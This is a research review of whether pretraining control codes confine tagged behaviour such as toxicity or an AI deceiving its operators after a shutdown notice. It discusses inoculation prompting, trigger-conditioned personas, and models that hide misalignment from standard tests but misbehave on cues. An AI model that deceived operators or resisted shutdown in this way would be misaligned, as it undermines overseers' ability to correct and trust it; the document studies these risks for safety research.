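# Control codes and metadata in pretraining: does the labelled behaviour appear when the label is missing?

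## Control codes and what it means for one to leak

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. It writes by drawing one token after another according to those probabilities. Most of what it can do comes from pretraining, a long first stage in which developers run hundreds of billions of tokens or more through it, much of that from the web, and adjust it so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Fine-tuning then turns the model into an assistant, using far less text.

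For a text x consisting of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole is a product of these next-token guesses:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining raises the probability a model assigns to the texts in its corpus, whether they are encyclopedia articles or strings of insults. A model that has seen plenty of both can continue a prompt in either style, and the start of the prompt largely determines which one it uses.

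A control code is a token or short string that the developer places before a training text to state its source, topic, quality or some other property. With a code c in front of every text, the model learns a different quantity:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The model now bases each prediction on the code as well as the preceding words, so a user can choose the kind of text by choosing the code. But a model trained only on coded text has had no practice at p(x), predicting text without a code. When a prompt has no code, the model can only infer the type of document from the wording, as ordinary models always must. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that a few sentences in the style of Reddit can put an ordinary model into a "Reddit mode", so whoever writes the prompt can influence which mode the model enters.

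Some codes name a source or domain. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put one at the start of every training sequence. The model then continues "A knife" as a frightening story under the code Horror and as a product review under the code Reviews. Other codes are web addresses. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". Codes can also give a score. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) graded documents from one to five and prefixed them with a label from "low" to "high". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model of that name, describes putting a string before each training text that gives its content type, language, domain and source.

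Developers differ on whether the model should learn to predict the code as well as the text. Gao and colleagues left the code out of the training objective, Cui and colleagues kept it in, and the Step 3.5 Flash team kept it in for about 3.8 trillion tokens and then dropped it. The choice mostly affects efficiency when the code is at the start of a document. It matters more when a tag can appear mid-text, because a model that can predict the tag can also produce it, and a developer can then watch for the tag or block it.

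### Why a developer would want a tag on bad behaviour

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist shutdown, and some evidence suggests that training on it affects a model's behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each test question described a scenario and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model trained after most discussion of AI had been removed from its corpus, and 51% for one trained with extra synthetic documents about misaligned AIs.

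The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing would score 50% on these questions. On a second set of questions, which had no matching documents, the extra documents made no difference (40% for both models). Removal still had an effect on that second set, where the figure dropped from 40% to 22%.

Tice and colleagues argue that a model trained without this material probably lacks knowledge of what is at stake in such situations, which is one reason not to simply delete it. Documents in which an AI considered the misaligned action and declined it lowered the rate to 9%, much further than deletion did. Deletion would also be a problem for developers who hope to use AI for safety research, because they need a model with knowledge of how AI systems go wrong.

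Tags seem to let a model learn from undesirable text while steering it away from imitation. That was the stated aim of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which marked individual sentences as good or bad. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (Roger Dearnaley, 2023) turned the result into a safety proposal. A developer would run a classifier over the whole pretraining corpus and enclose every passage of deceit between an opening and a closing tag, with further tags for power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy. During generation, the software would set the probability of the opening tag to zero. The model would have learned in detail what deceit is but would have no way to begin a passage of it. The tag's probability just before suppression would also serve as a warning sign.

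Dearnaley's tags mainly mark human misconduct. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025) focused on text about AI and called for small experiments to compare remedies. The discussion under the post included training with codes, under the name conditional pretraining, among other methods. One commenter worried that a special token for the AI's good persona might backfire, because a jailbreak that pushed the model into the opposite persona would bring out all the bad behaviours together.

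At least one group, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), has built something close to this. In *Safety Pretraining*, they inserted copies of a token for potentially unsafe content at random positions in every unsafe training segment, amounting to 5% of the segment's length. They never inserted it in safe text. Their decoding method steers away from continuations in which that token becomes likely.

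All these schemes assume that the behaviour never appears without the tag, since otherwise banning the tag would not stop the behaviour. This assumption can fail in two ways. The classifier may miss some of the deceit, so that coverage (the share of the domain's documents that carry the code) is incomplete and the model sees untagged examples. Or coverage may be complete and the model may still produce the behaviour from an untagged prompt, because the prompt resembles the documents that were tagged in training.

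### Four test conditions

Suppose a developer tags every training document in which an AI deceives its operators. Those documents are the coded domain. A test of the finished model can include the tag or leave it out, and the prompt can resemble the coded domain (an AI system reads a notice of its own shutdown) or be unrelated to it (a question about baking bread). Combining these options gives four test conditions.

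| | Prompt resembles the coded domain | Prompt does not resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Code present | The situation in training; the behaviour should appear | Shows how far the code alone shifts the output |
| Code absent | Shows whether similar content can stand in for the code | Ordinary use, and the usual ground of standard tests |

Leakage occurs when the behaviour of a coded domain appears in response to a prompt without the code. Strictly, that covers the whole bottom row. The case of interest is the bottom left, where the code is absent but the content resembles the coded domain. A tag is useful only if it prevents leakage there, since an AI doesn't need one to stay honest about unrelated topics such as bread.

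The deception rate for the shutdown story without the tag is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the model deceives in 80% of continuations with the tag and the story, in 30% with the story alone, and in 1% with the bread question. The 30% should be compared with the rate for a model trained on the same documents without tags. If that model also deceives in 30% of continuations when given the story, tagging has not confined the behaviour. If it deceives in 75%, tagging has confined much of the behaviour, although some still leaks when the tag is missing.

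The prompt also matters. A model that continues a story about a deceitful AI with more deceit is just predicting the story well. It becomes a problem for the developer when a deployed assistant receives a real shutdown notice that reads like the opening of such a story, because the assistant may then respond with deceit.

Few experiments fill in the whole table. Gao and colleagues measured offensive output by letting the model write from an empty prompt, with or without a Wikipedia address in front, which leaves the left-hand column blank. Korbak and colleagues placed the token for good text before generation by default. That is a sensible way to use their model, but it does not count as leaving the code out, because the token is itself an instruction against the bad behaviour, which a prompt with no code lacks. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned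 Neologisms*, come closest to the case of interest. They dropped their special token, kept some of the surrounding wording, and found more misaligned answers than under a neutral prompt.

Results from the bottom-right cell are a poor substitute for results from the bottom-left one, as research on fine-tuning has shown. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined models after several treatments meant to prevent misbehaviour from spreading. One was inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model on unwanted behaviour under a prompt that asks for it, so that the model shows less of it once the prompt is gone. Some of the models showed no misalignment on standard evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the training context. These were fine-tuned models without pretraining codes, so the result doesn't transfer directly. Still, it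 means developers can infer very little about a model's behaviour on related prompts from a clean score on unrelated ones.

### Failures that are easy to mistake for leakage

A code can fail to work even when it is present. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, trained the language model GPT-2 further on documents, some of which began with a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token, then put the "nontoxic" token before their test prompts. The share of innocuous prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 48% to 44%. The model had barely learned to use the code. This was not a leak, because the code was present throughout. If an experiment finds no difference between coded and uncoded prompts, researchers first need to check whether the model learned to use the code, because a code that doesn't affect the behaviour can't confine it either.

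A model trained with codes can also perform worse when the codes are missing. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on text with web addresses scored 28.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while an ordinary model scored 42.7. They fixed this with a cooldown, a last stretch of pretraining on text without codes. Higuchi and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a related loss on artificial languages. Models trained with codes were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt without codes, but caught up when the prompt was longer.

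Without control codes, a model loses performance when it fails to infer from the wording what kind of text it has been given. The leakage discussed here happens when the model does infer the kind of text and so produces the tagged behaviour without the tag. A longer prompt may therefore restore performance but also cause leakage, and a benchmark score that holds steady without codes is no evidence that the tagged behaviour appears only with its tag.

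### How the experiments measure toxicity

Several experiments on control codes use toxic language as their example of bad behaviour, mainly because a program can score it easily. The usual scorer is Perspective API, a commercial classifier that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a passage is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers usually count a passage as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more.

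Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The prompts average about twelve tokens, and roughly 22,000 of them are themselves toxic while 77,000 are not. The model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the classifier scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. For GPT-2, expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones, and toxicity probability was 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones.

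Both measures describe the worst of many attempts, so they tend to be high. If every continuation had the same independent chance q of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, and a q of only 2.6% would give 0.48. Real prompts differ in q, so the average q behind a score of 0.48 is somewhat higher. *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual model, notes that both figures rise with the number of continuations, so results from 10 continuations are not directly comparable with results from 25.

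The classifier overrates the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities and of text in African American English, and it relies heavily on swear words. Three of the researchers behind RealToxicityPrompts rated 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, and their ratings correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.65, compared with 0.83 for text written by people. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) used human ratings as its primary measure and kept the automatic scores for comparison with earlier work.

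The prompt set is convenient for testing leakage because, when the coded domain is toxic text, its toxic openings resemble that domain and its non-toxic openings do not. This supplies the content half of the four-way test, so an experimenter only needs to add or remove the code. Korbak and colleagues and Gao and colleagues measured toxicity differently, as the average score from another classifier, Detoxify, over 4,096 samples that the model wrote without prompts. An average over all samples is far lower than a worst-of-25 figure for the same model, and unprompted samples cannot show whether a prompt's resemblance to the coded domain affects toxicity.

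## What probability predicts when the code is missing

Suppose a model has learned the statistics of its corpus perfectly, and a user gives it a prompt x without a code. The model's best prediction for a continuation y is an average over the kinds of text that the codes stand for, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | x, c), summed over all codes c

The factor p(y | x, c) is what the model would predict if it had the code. The weight p(c | x) is the posterior over codes, which follows from Bayes' rule:

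p(c | x) = p(c) · p(x | c) / p(x)

Here p(c) is the share of the corpus that belongs to code c, and p(x | c) is how often those texts begin with the prompt x. Keskar and colleagues used the same rule to trace passages back to their likely sources. A prompt that resembles the coded domain raises that domain's posterior probability, and the model's output shifts towards the domain's behaviour.

Suppose an AI deceives its operators in 80% of the coded stories that open with a shutdown notice, and in 1% of other texts that open the same way. If the notice makes it 29% probable that the text belongs to the coded domain, the model should continue with deceit about 24% of the time (0.29 × 80% + 0.71 × 1%). A model that never did so would predict its corpus less accurately. Some leakage is therefore correct inference, and isn't necessarily a sign of a fault in the training.

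### Whether language models infer a source

Xie, Liang and colleagues developed a theory of this kind in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assume that each document has a hidden concept, such as the usual format of a Wikipedia biography, which a model has to infer to predict the next words well. Their equation is the one above with concepts in place of codes. They proved, for a simplified statistical model of text, that the posterior settles on the right concept as the number of examples in the prompt grows, because the likelihood of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to that of the right one.

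The proof also covers prompts that look unlike any natural document, as long as each example gives more information about the concept than the odd format takes away. This matters for leakage because a real shutdown notice pasted into a chat window is also an unusual way for a document to begin.

The proof assumes a perfect fit to the training distribution, which no real model has. Small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial data behaved as predicted, with accuracy rising as the examples became longer and more numerous. But larger networks did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so a low loss doesn't guarantee good inference about the source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the process "amortized" inference. In pretraining, the model learns a shortcut that it uses instead of running Bayes' rule on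 each prompt. The shortcut gives roughly the same answers as Bayes' rule on familiar kinds of text but may fail on unfamiliar ones.

A developer can try to keep the model from inferring the code from the prompt. Castillo and colleagues built a model with a separate input for codes, which the text of the prompt cannot alter. When a developer sets that input, p(c | x) drops out of the prediction. If nobody sets it, the model predicts the codes from the text so far and conditions on its own predictions, so p(c | x) returns, although a developer can now read and override it.

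### How much a missing code should count

A missing code is evidence about where a text came from. If a developer tags most texts from one domain and no others, an untagged text probably comes from outside that domain.

Let the coded domain make up a share q of the corpus. A share s of its documents carries the code (this is the coverage), and a share t of all other documents carries a code too, either one of their own or this one by mistake. For an uncoded text, the odds that it belongs to the domain are:

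odds = q(1 − s) / ((1 − q)(1 − t)) × likelihood ratio of the prompt

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the prompt's words are inside the domain than outside it. The table gives the resulting probabilities for a domain that makes up 4% of the corpus, assuming no other text carries a code. The figures are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

| Likelihood ratio of the prompt | No codes used | 90% of the domain coded | 99% of the domain coded |
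|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 29% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 81% | 29% |

Tagging 90% of the domain cuts the odds that untagged text comes from it by a factor of ten. A few tokens of a prompt can offset this, because likelihood ratios multiply from token to token. If each token is 1.5 times as probable inside the domain as outside it, six more tokens offset 90% coverage and twelve offset 99%. Partial coverage therefore helps with short or ambiguous prompts but does little when the prompt is a page of text in the domain's style.

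The choice of measure can also make the benefit look smaller. For the prompt with a likelihood ratio of 10 and the deception rates from the example above, coverage of 90% cuts deceit from 24% of continuations to 4%. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, and the equivalent measure for deceit falls only from 99.9% to 65%.

Missed tags raise the odds more than wrong tags do. If the classifier misses a further tenth of the domain, so that s drops from 90% to 80%, the odds double. If it wrongly tags a tenth of all ordinary text, the odds rise by only a ninth. A developer concerned only with leakage should therefore err towards over-tagging, though this causes other problems.

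Lee, Han and Yun (2026) ran into those problems in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They put a special token before hazardous sentences in a corpus of biology papers, then fine-tuned the model to refuse hazardous questions when the token was absent. By adjusting a threshold, they varied the share of sentences marked from 25% to 86%. Marking about 40% gave the best balance of safety and usefulness on multiple-choice tests. With less marking, the model answered more hazardous questions correctly without the token, and with more marking it did worse on ordinary virology. The amount of marking only partly explains these results, because much of the effect came from the refusal training. The combined score for safety and usefulness was 0.83 at the best threshold and still 0.70 when they marked nothing.

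The odds formula assumes that documents are missed at random. Lee and colleagues chose which sentences to mark by how close their wording was to two sets of keywords, so the unmarked sentences were not a random sample. When misses depend on wording, 1 − s should be the share missed among documents like the prompt. For example, a classifier with 90% coverage overall may catch nearly every blatant lie and hardly any subtle ones. The 90% figure would then understate coverage for blatant prompts and greatly overstate it for subtle ones.

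### Three ways to arrange the codes

Some developers put a code on every text, as Keskar and colleagues did and as the *Step 3.5 Flash* team did more recently. Both s and t are then 1, and the odds come out as zero divided by zero. The corpus contains no uncoded text, so the model can't learn any statistics about it. When the code is missing, the model might average over the whole corpus, as if the code were unknown, which would give as much leakage as training without codes. It might also respond as it would to an unfamiliar code. Only a test can show which happens, because probability theory doesn't predict it.

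Most proposals to tag bad behaviour would code only the bad part of the corpus, so a missing code does count as evidence that a text is from elsewhere. With full coverage and no codes on ordinary text, s is 1 and t is 0. The odds are then zero whatever the prompt, because every uncoded text in training came from outside the domain, and the predicted leakage is zero too. Given an uncoded shutdown notice, a perfect learner would continue it as other uncoded documents do, perhaps as an office memo or a story in which the AI complies.

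Full coverage helps only if the corpus also contains untagged documents that begin like the bad ones but end well. If every text that opens with a shutdown notice ends in deceit and carries the tag, the likelihood ratio is infinite. Zero times infinity is undefined, so the developer is in the same position as with a code on every text.

Other developers want their model to work normally without codes, so they leave the codes off some of the training text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, which uses the same decomposition as above, hid the codes on a random half of the texts. Gao and colleagues used a cooldown, a final stage of training without codes. If the uncoded text is a fair sample of the whole corpus, s equals t, the two terms cancel, and a missing code is not evidence of anything. The probabilities are then those in the "No codes used"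 column of the table.

A developer could put codes on all of the domain's text for the first 90% of training and on none of it for the rest, correctly report 90% coverage, and get none of the tenfold reduction. The last 10% would train the model directly to continue uncoded text from the domain in the domain's manner. To avoid this, the developer could keep the codes on the bad documents during the cooldown, or leave those documents out of it, so that only ordinary text appears without a code.

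### Taught leakage and added leakage

Leakage can therefore have two sources. Taught leakage is what a perfect learner would show after training on the same corpus, and it comes from documents that the classifier missed or the developer deliberately left uncoded. Added leakage is anything beyond that, and it occurs when a network gives too little weight to the missing code as evidence against the behaviour. Better tagging reduces taught leakage but may not reduce added leakage.

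The baseline model trained without tags can separate the two. Multiplying its odds by (1 − s)/(1 − t) gives the predicted odds for the tagged model, without requiring q or the likelihood ratio. In the imagined shutdown test, the untagged model deceived 75% of the time and the tagged model 30%. If the deception rates are 80% inside the domain and 1% outside, the predicted rate for the tagged model is about 11% at 99% coverage, and the other 19 percentage points of its 30% are added leakage. At 90% coverage the predicted rate would be 48%, so the observed 30% would be lower than the corpus alone explains.

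No pretraining experiment has been set up in quite this way, but Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one with fine-tuning in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. Most of their training examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and writing in all capitals. A prompt that asked for the unwanted trait served as the code. A quarter of the training examples were clean, meaning they had ordinary prompts and lacked the unwanted trait. The researchers then scored the unwanted trait from 0 to 100 under prompts that didn't ask for it, and averaged the scores over six pairs of traits.

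The leakage score was 22.4 when none of the uncoded examples contained the unwanted behaviour. It rose to 29.7 when 5% of them did, to 43.8 at 25% and to 58.9 at 50%, and this increase is taught leakage. Putting clean examples under the code had little effect, as we would expect from the formula. The score was 20.1 when half of the coded examples were clean.

The starting figure of 22.4 also includes some added leakage. Models fine-tuned on clean examples alone averaged about 16 on the same scale, since even ordinary answers get some points for traits like sycophancy. The uncoded examples cannot explain the remaining six or seven points. This gap varied greatly between traits. For harmful financial advice, the model trained with codes scored 28.6 and the clean one scored 3.9, while for poetic style the model trained with codes leaked less than the clean one.

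Dymkiewicz and colleagues also compared different prompts on identical training examples, 5% of them clean. When every example carried the code, the average leakage score was about 53. Giving just the clean examples a single neutral prompt instead lowered it to 43, and giving them varied ordinary prompts lowered it to 35. For poetic style, though, the single neutral prompt increased leakage. This is some evidence that putting the code on every example is a poor way to confine a behaviour, and that a small amount of uncoded good text helps. But these models had already learned stable behaviour on uncoded prompts before fine-tuning, which a model pretrained with a code on every text would not have done.

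### Why a network may leak despite full coverage

A network turns the whole prompt into internal activations, and a shutdown notice produces many of the same activations with or without a tag. When training makes deceit more probable after the tag and the notice together, it can strengthen deceit's association with the tag, the notice or both. If it strengthens the association with the notice, the network will later produce some deceit after the notice alone.

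How strongly training ties a behaviour to a label depends on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model instructed to answer only in German. Each request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German, even when they mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists from a model without the German instruction, and the requests for these didn't mention Michael. Trained on both sets, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

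Their explanation is that the name and the task always occurred together in the first set, so the examples couldn't show which one went with German. Training favoured the task because it was the larger feature. The added lists had the same task without the German influence, so training linked German to the name instead. When the researchers added general instruction data rather than number lists, the effect vanished. For control codes, this suggests that a large amount of unrelated web text may not teach a network that the tag matters. Untagged text that closely resembles the tagged documents should work much better, as the odds formula already implied.

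Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they measured the name's effect on unrelated questions, whereas leakage would be the task's effect without the name. They also describe a more relevant earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues. A model fine-tuned on 90 examples of a persona, all with a trigger, showed the persona even when the trigger was missing. When trained on the same 90 examples plus 3,000 benign ones, it showed the persona only with the trigger.

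A model can evidently associate some of what it learns with an arbitrary tag that appears in the same training data. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of inoculation prompting by Riché and Warncke, in which irrelevant fixed phrases reproduced a substantial share of the effect of prompts that described the unwanted behaviour.

Shared activations also make it hard to guess which prompts will leak. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on harmful advice under a prompt that called the model a malicious assistant. The smaller of their two models gave misaligned answers 48% of the time under that prompt and 1.2% of the time without a system prompt. They then tried many other prompts and compared two ways to predict which would bring the behaviour back. Similarity between the model's activations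 under a prompt and those from training had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, where 1 means identical ordering. Similarity between the texts of the prompts had a correlation of 0.67. For a second behaviour, writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. These correlations don't establish that similar activations cause the leakage.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code under an inoculation prompt became broadly misaligned when the test prompt was "You write secure code". This is especially odd because that prompt, as evidence about the source, should make insecure code less likely. Researchers who choose test prompts that resemble the coded domain could therefore miss some of the prompts that leak most.

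## CTRL: a model trained with a code on every text

CTRL is the oldest of the six cases. Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce Research released it in 2019, when its 1.63 billion parameters made it the largest publicly available language model. It is tiny by current standards, and it only continues text because it was not fine-tuned as an assistant. It still matters for the question of leakage because every text it was trained on had a code. Of the three ways to arrange codes, this is the only one where probability theory can't be used to predict how the model behaves when the code is missing.

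The 140 GB of training text came from about fifty sources, including Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, free e-books from Project Gutenberg, news articles and dozens of Reddit forums. Each source had its own domain code. The researchers joined the documents into one stream, cut it into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, and added the domain code as the first token of every sequence. A sequence from the middle of a novel therefore also began with the code Books.

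Some domains had additional codes within the text. A review could start with "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, and a Reddit post could start with "Title:" or "Text:". Documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, had the domain code Links and started with the page's address. These additional codes were mostly at the start of a document, so a sequence from the middle of a long page had no address. The model also learned to predict these codes like any other text, and it can generate them without being prompted to. For example, given the domain code Reviews and the prompt "A knife" but no rating, it wrote one sentence and then "Rating: 4.0".

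### One opening under several codes

Given the opening "My neighbor is", CTRL wrote about a jerk next door under the code Relationships and about a neighbour threatening to sue over a swimming pool under Legal. It continued "Anarchism is" as an encyclopedia definition under Wikipedia and as something like an old political pamphlet under Books. CTRL can also write from codes alone. The code Reviews produced praise for a hair product when combined with a rating of 5.0, and a complaint about a flimsy case when combined with a rating of 1.0.

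Web addresses allow finer control. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address that contained the date 20 September 2007 and a headline about the US president meeting the British prime minister. Given this address, CTRL wrote a news story about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. When they changed the year to 2014, the story was about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018 it was about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The model had learned roughly which names go with which years, though Blair had left office three months before the first date.

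An address like this is partly a code and partly content, since a prompt that opened with the same date and headline would give the model much of the same information without any code.

Keskar and colleagues published samples of this kind but no success rates. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) measured some in *Plug and Play Language Models*, where they compared CTRL with their own method. Their prompts were short, neutral openings such as "The potato". Human raters found the intended sentiment in 76.7% of CTRL's texts, against 19.3% for unsteered GPT-2. For topics such as science or politics, the figures were 50.0% and 11.1%. The test used only 15 openings for sentiment and 20 for topics, but the gaps are large. CTRL had clearly learned to use its codes, at least when the prompt was neutral.

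### Recovering the code from the text

Keskar and colleagues also used the model in the opposite direction, to find out which domain a given text most probably came from. They call this source attribution, and it has three steps:

1. Put one domain code before the text and multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. The product is p(x | c).
2. Do the same with every other domain code.
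3. Multiply each result by the prior probability of its code, p(c), and rank the codes.

This is Bayes' rule without the final division by p(x), which is the same for every code and so cannot change the ranking.

The researchers gave every code the same prior, because they found that using each domain's share of the training text gave too much weight to the domains with the most data. As an invented example, suppose a sentence is 100 times as probable under Legal as under Links, but Links supplied 100 times as much text. Priors based on those shares would make the two codes tie, while equal priors make Legal 100 times as probable as Links. The published rankings therefore show only how well a text fits each domain. A model that had to predict uncoded text would need to weight the domains by their actual shares, so its predictions would lean further towards the big domains than these rankings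 do.

Three of the published results are below. Names that begin with "r/" are Reddit forums, and people use r/eli5 to ask for simple explanations.

| Text | Three most likely sources, in order |
|---|---|
| "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." | r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance, r/frugal |
| "Global warming is a lie", with a full stop at the end | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science |
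| The same words without the full stop | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |

Given eight words about a landlord, CTRL ranks the legal advice forum first among possible sources. A text's content alone evidently carries information about its code, and the kind of leakage that Bayes' rule predicts depends on this.

The last two rows differ only by a full stop. Without it, r/conspiracy drops out of the top three and r/eli5 moves to the top. The full stop multiplies each code's score by the probability of a full stop at that point under that code. The leading scores may have been so close that any small factor could reorder them, in which case an average over all the codes would hardly change. Or a full stop may be strong evidence about the source, because titles on some forums seldom end with one. A trivial edit to a prompt could then change the output a good deal. Keskar and colleagues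 listed the sources without their probabilities, so their results fit either explanation.

The rankings also follow topic more closely than opinion. The forum r/science is in the top three for both "Global warming is a lie" and "Global warming is a real phenomenon". Keskar and colleagues point out that competing claims often appear in the same contexts. A developer who tagged whole sources to mark AI deceit would have the same problem, since stories that condemn it and celebrate it may well come from the same website.

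Source attribution takes about fifty runs of the model, each with a different code in front of the text. Keskar and colleagues did not test whether CTRL also infers the source in a single run without a code. Its training did little to teach it this, because every text came with a code that identified its domain. A prompt without a code would also put an ordinary word in the first position, where the model had seen only codes.

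*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from Salesforce, turned the calculation into a method for steering text. It used a small model trained with two opposed codes, such as positive and negative, to update the probability of each code after every token. A larger model without codes wrote the text, with extra weight on tokens that made the wanted code more probable. This worked well, so the evidence about a code does build up token by token, as the theory assumes.

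But the calculation still took place outside the network, with both codes supplied. Krause and colleagues also found that models trained only to predict text after a code were worse at identifying the right code than models also trained to identify it. Training on prediction alone seems to leave some of the evidence about the code unused.

### When the code and the prompt disagree

None of the experiments with CTRL described here left out the code. Several used a code that didn't fit the prompt, which gives some idea of how much a prompt can counteract a code.

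Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL a French title with the code Politics, which stands for a Reddit forum. They found no such combination in the training data. CTRL continued in French with a post about American immigration policy, laid out like a Reddit post and ending with an invented address on that forum. The layout came from the code and the language from the prompt. These were easy to combine because a text can be both in French and in the style of a forum. It is harder when the code and the prompt call for opposite values of the same property.

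Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, set up that harder conflict with sentiment. They took thousands of text openings from OpenWebText as prompts and sorted them by the sentiment of GPT-2's continuations. A prompt counted as negative if all 25 continuations were negative, positive if at least 24 were positive, and neutral if 12 or 13 were positive. They then placed CTRL's Reviews code and a rating before each prompt. The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier judged positive.

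| Prompts | GPT-2, no code | CTRL, rating 5.0 | CTRL, rating 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 99% | not reported | 79% |
| Neutral | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| Negative | 0% | 19% | not reported |

On neutral prompts, changing the rating moved the share by 24 percentage points. When the prompt contradicted the rating, the output followed the prompt about four times out of five. The remaining fifth may overstate the rating's effect, because the researchers had picked these prompts for the extreme results GPT-2 gave on them, and another model would probably have been less extreme whatever the rating. Running CTRL with a rating that agreed with the prompt would have settled this.

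Liu and colleagues attribute this to CTRL having learned its ratings from Amazon reviews, and say it behaves like a standard language model on prompts from elsewhere. On this account, when a code and a kind of prompt have never occurred together, the model's output depends mostly on the prompt.

Krause and colleagues found an even weaker effect with the openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long. Human raters scored the continuations for positivity from 1 to 5. The review rating made no difference, with average scores of 2.86 for the top rating and 2.90 for the bottom one. The Reviews code itself did have an effect, since around 30% of the continuations resembled Amazon reviews, compared with 8% for GPT-2. In one published pair, the two continuations of an office scene were identical for six sentences, and the one meant to be positive then continued with "How could this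 be happening again?"

The results differ from those of the earlier test partly because Krause and colleagues always took the most probable next token, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled. Always taking the most probable token hides any shift too small to change which token ranks first. The longer prompts probably mattered too, because a paragraph of fiction constrains what comes next much more than "The potato" does. Krause and colleagues also tried a mixed code, "Books Rating:", to bring the ratings into the right domain, but it had no noticeable effect on tone.

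Codes for whole domains were more effective than ratings. For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) collected 23,679 openings of six to nine words from Wikipedia articles about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. They ran CTRL on the same openings under three codes: Wikipedia, which matched the source of the openings, and Opinion and Thought, which stood for Reddit forums where people debate their views or post passing thoughts. A classifier then scored the output for "regard", or how favourably a text portrays the person it is about.

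For openings about African Americans, 25% of the texts showed negative regard under the Wikipedia code, 32% under Thought and 34% under Opinion. Positive regard appeared in 22% under Wikipedia, 11% under Thought and 12% under Opinion. The figures for European Americans were almost the same. Dhamala and colleagues suggest that the forum codes produce more polarised text because they stand for social media, where people express opinions.

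The subject of the prompt made a bigger difference than the code. For openings about actors, negative regard stayed between 5% and 11% under all three codes, less than a third of the rate for the openings sorted by race. Wikipedia's own sentences show a smaller gap, so some of the difference comes from the source material. The classifier also appears to have scored each opening together with its continuation, which would understate the codes' effect. Less than 0.5% of the texts were toxic, too few for a useful comparison of the codes.

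Gehman and colleagues chose prompts that were much more likely to lead to toxic text. They ran CTRL on their toxic and non-toxic prompts, which are openings of web texts, once with the Links code, which matches the source of the prompts, and once with the Wikipedia code. The table gives the toxicity probability, again based on 25 continuations per prompt.

| Code | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
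|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.44 |

When the model wrote without a prompt, the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text than the Links code. A prompt of about twelve tokens removed most of that advantage. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, the figures for toxic prompts would mean that 7.3% of single continuations were toxic under Links and 6.6% under Wikipedia. For non-toxic prompts, the rates would be 2.7% and 2.3%. Switching from Links to Wikipedia lowers the rate by between a tenth and a sixth, while switching from a non-toxic to a toxic prompt nearly triples it.

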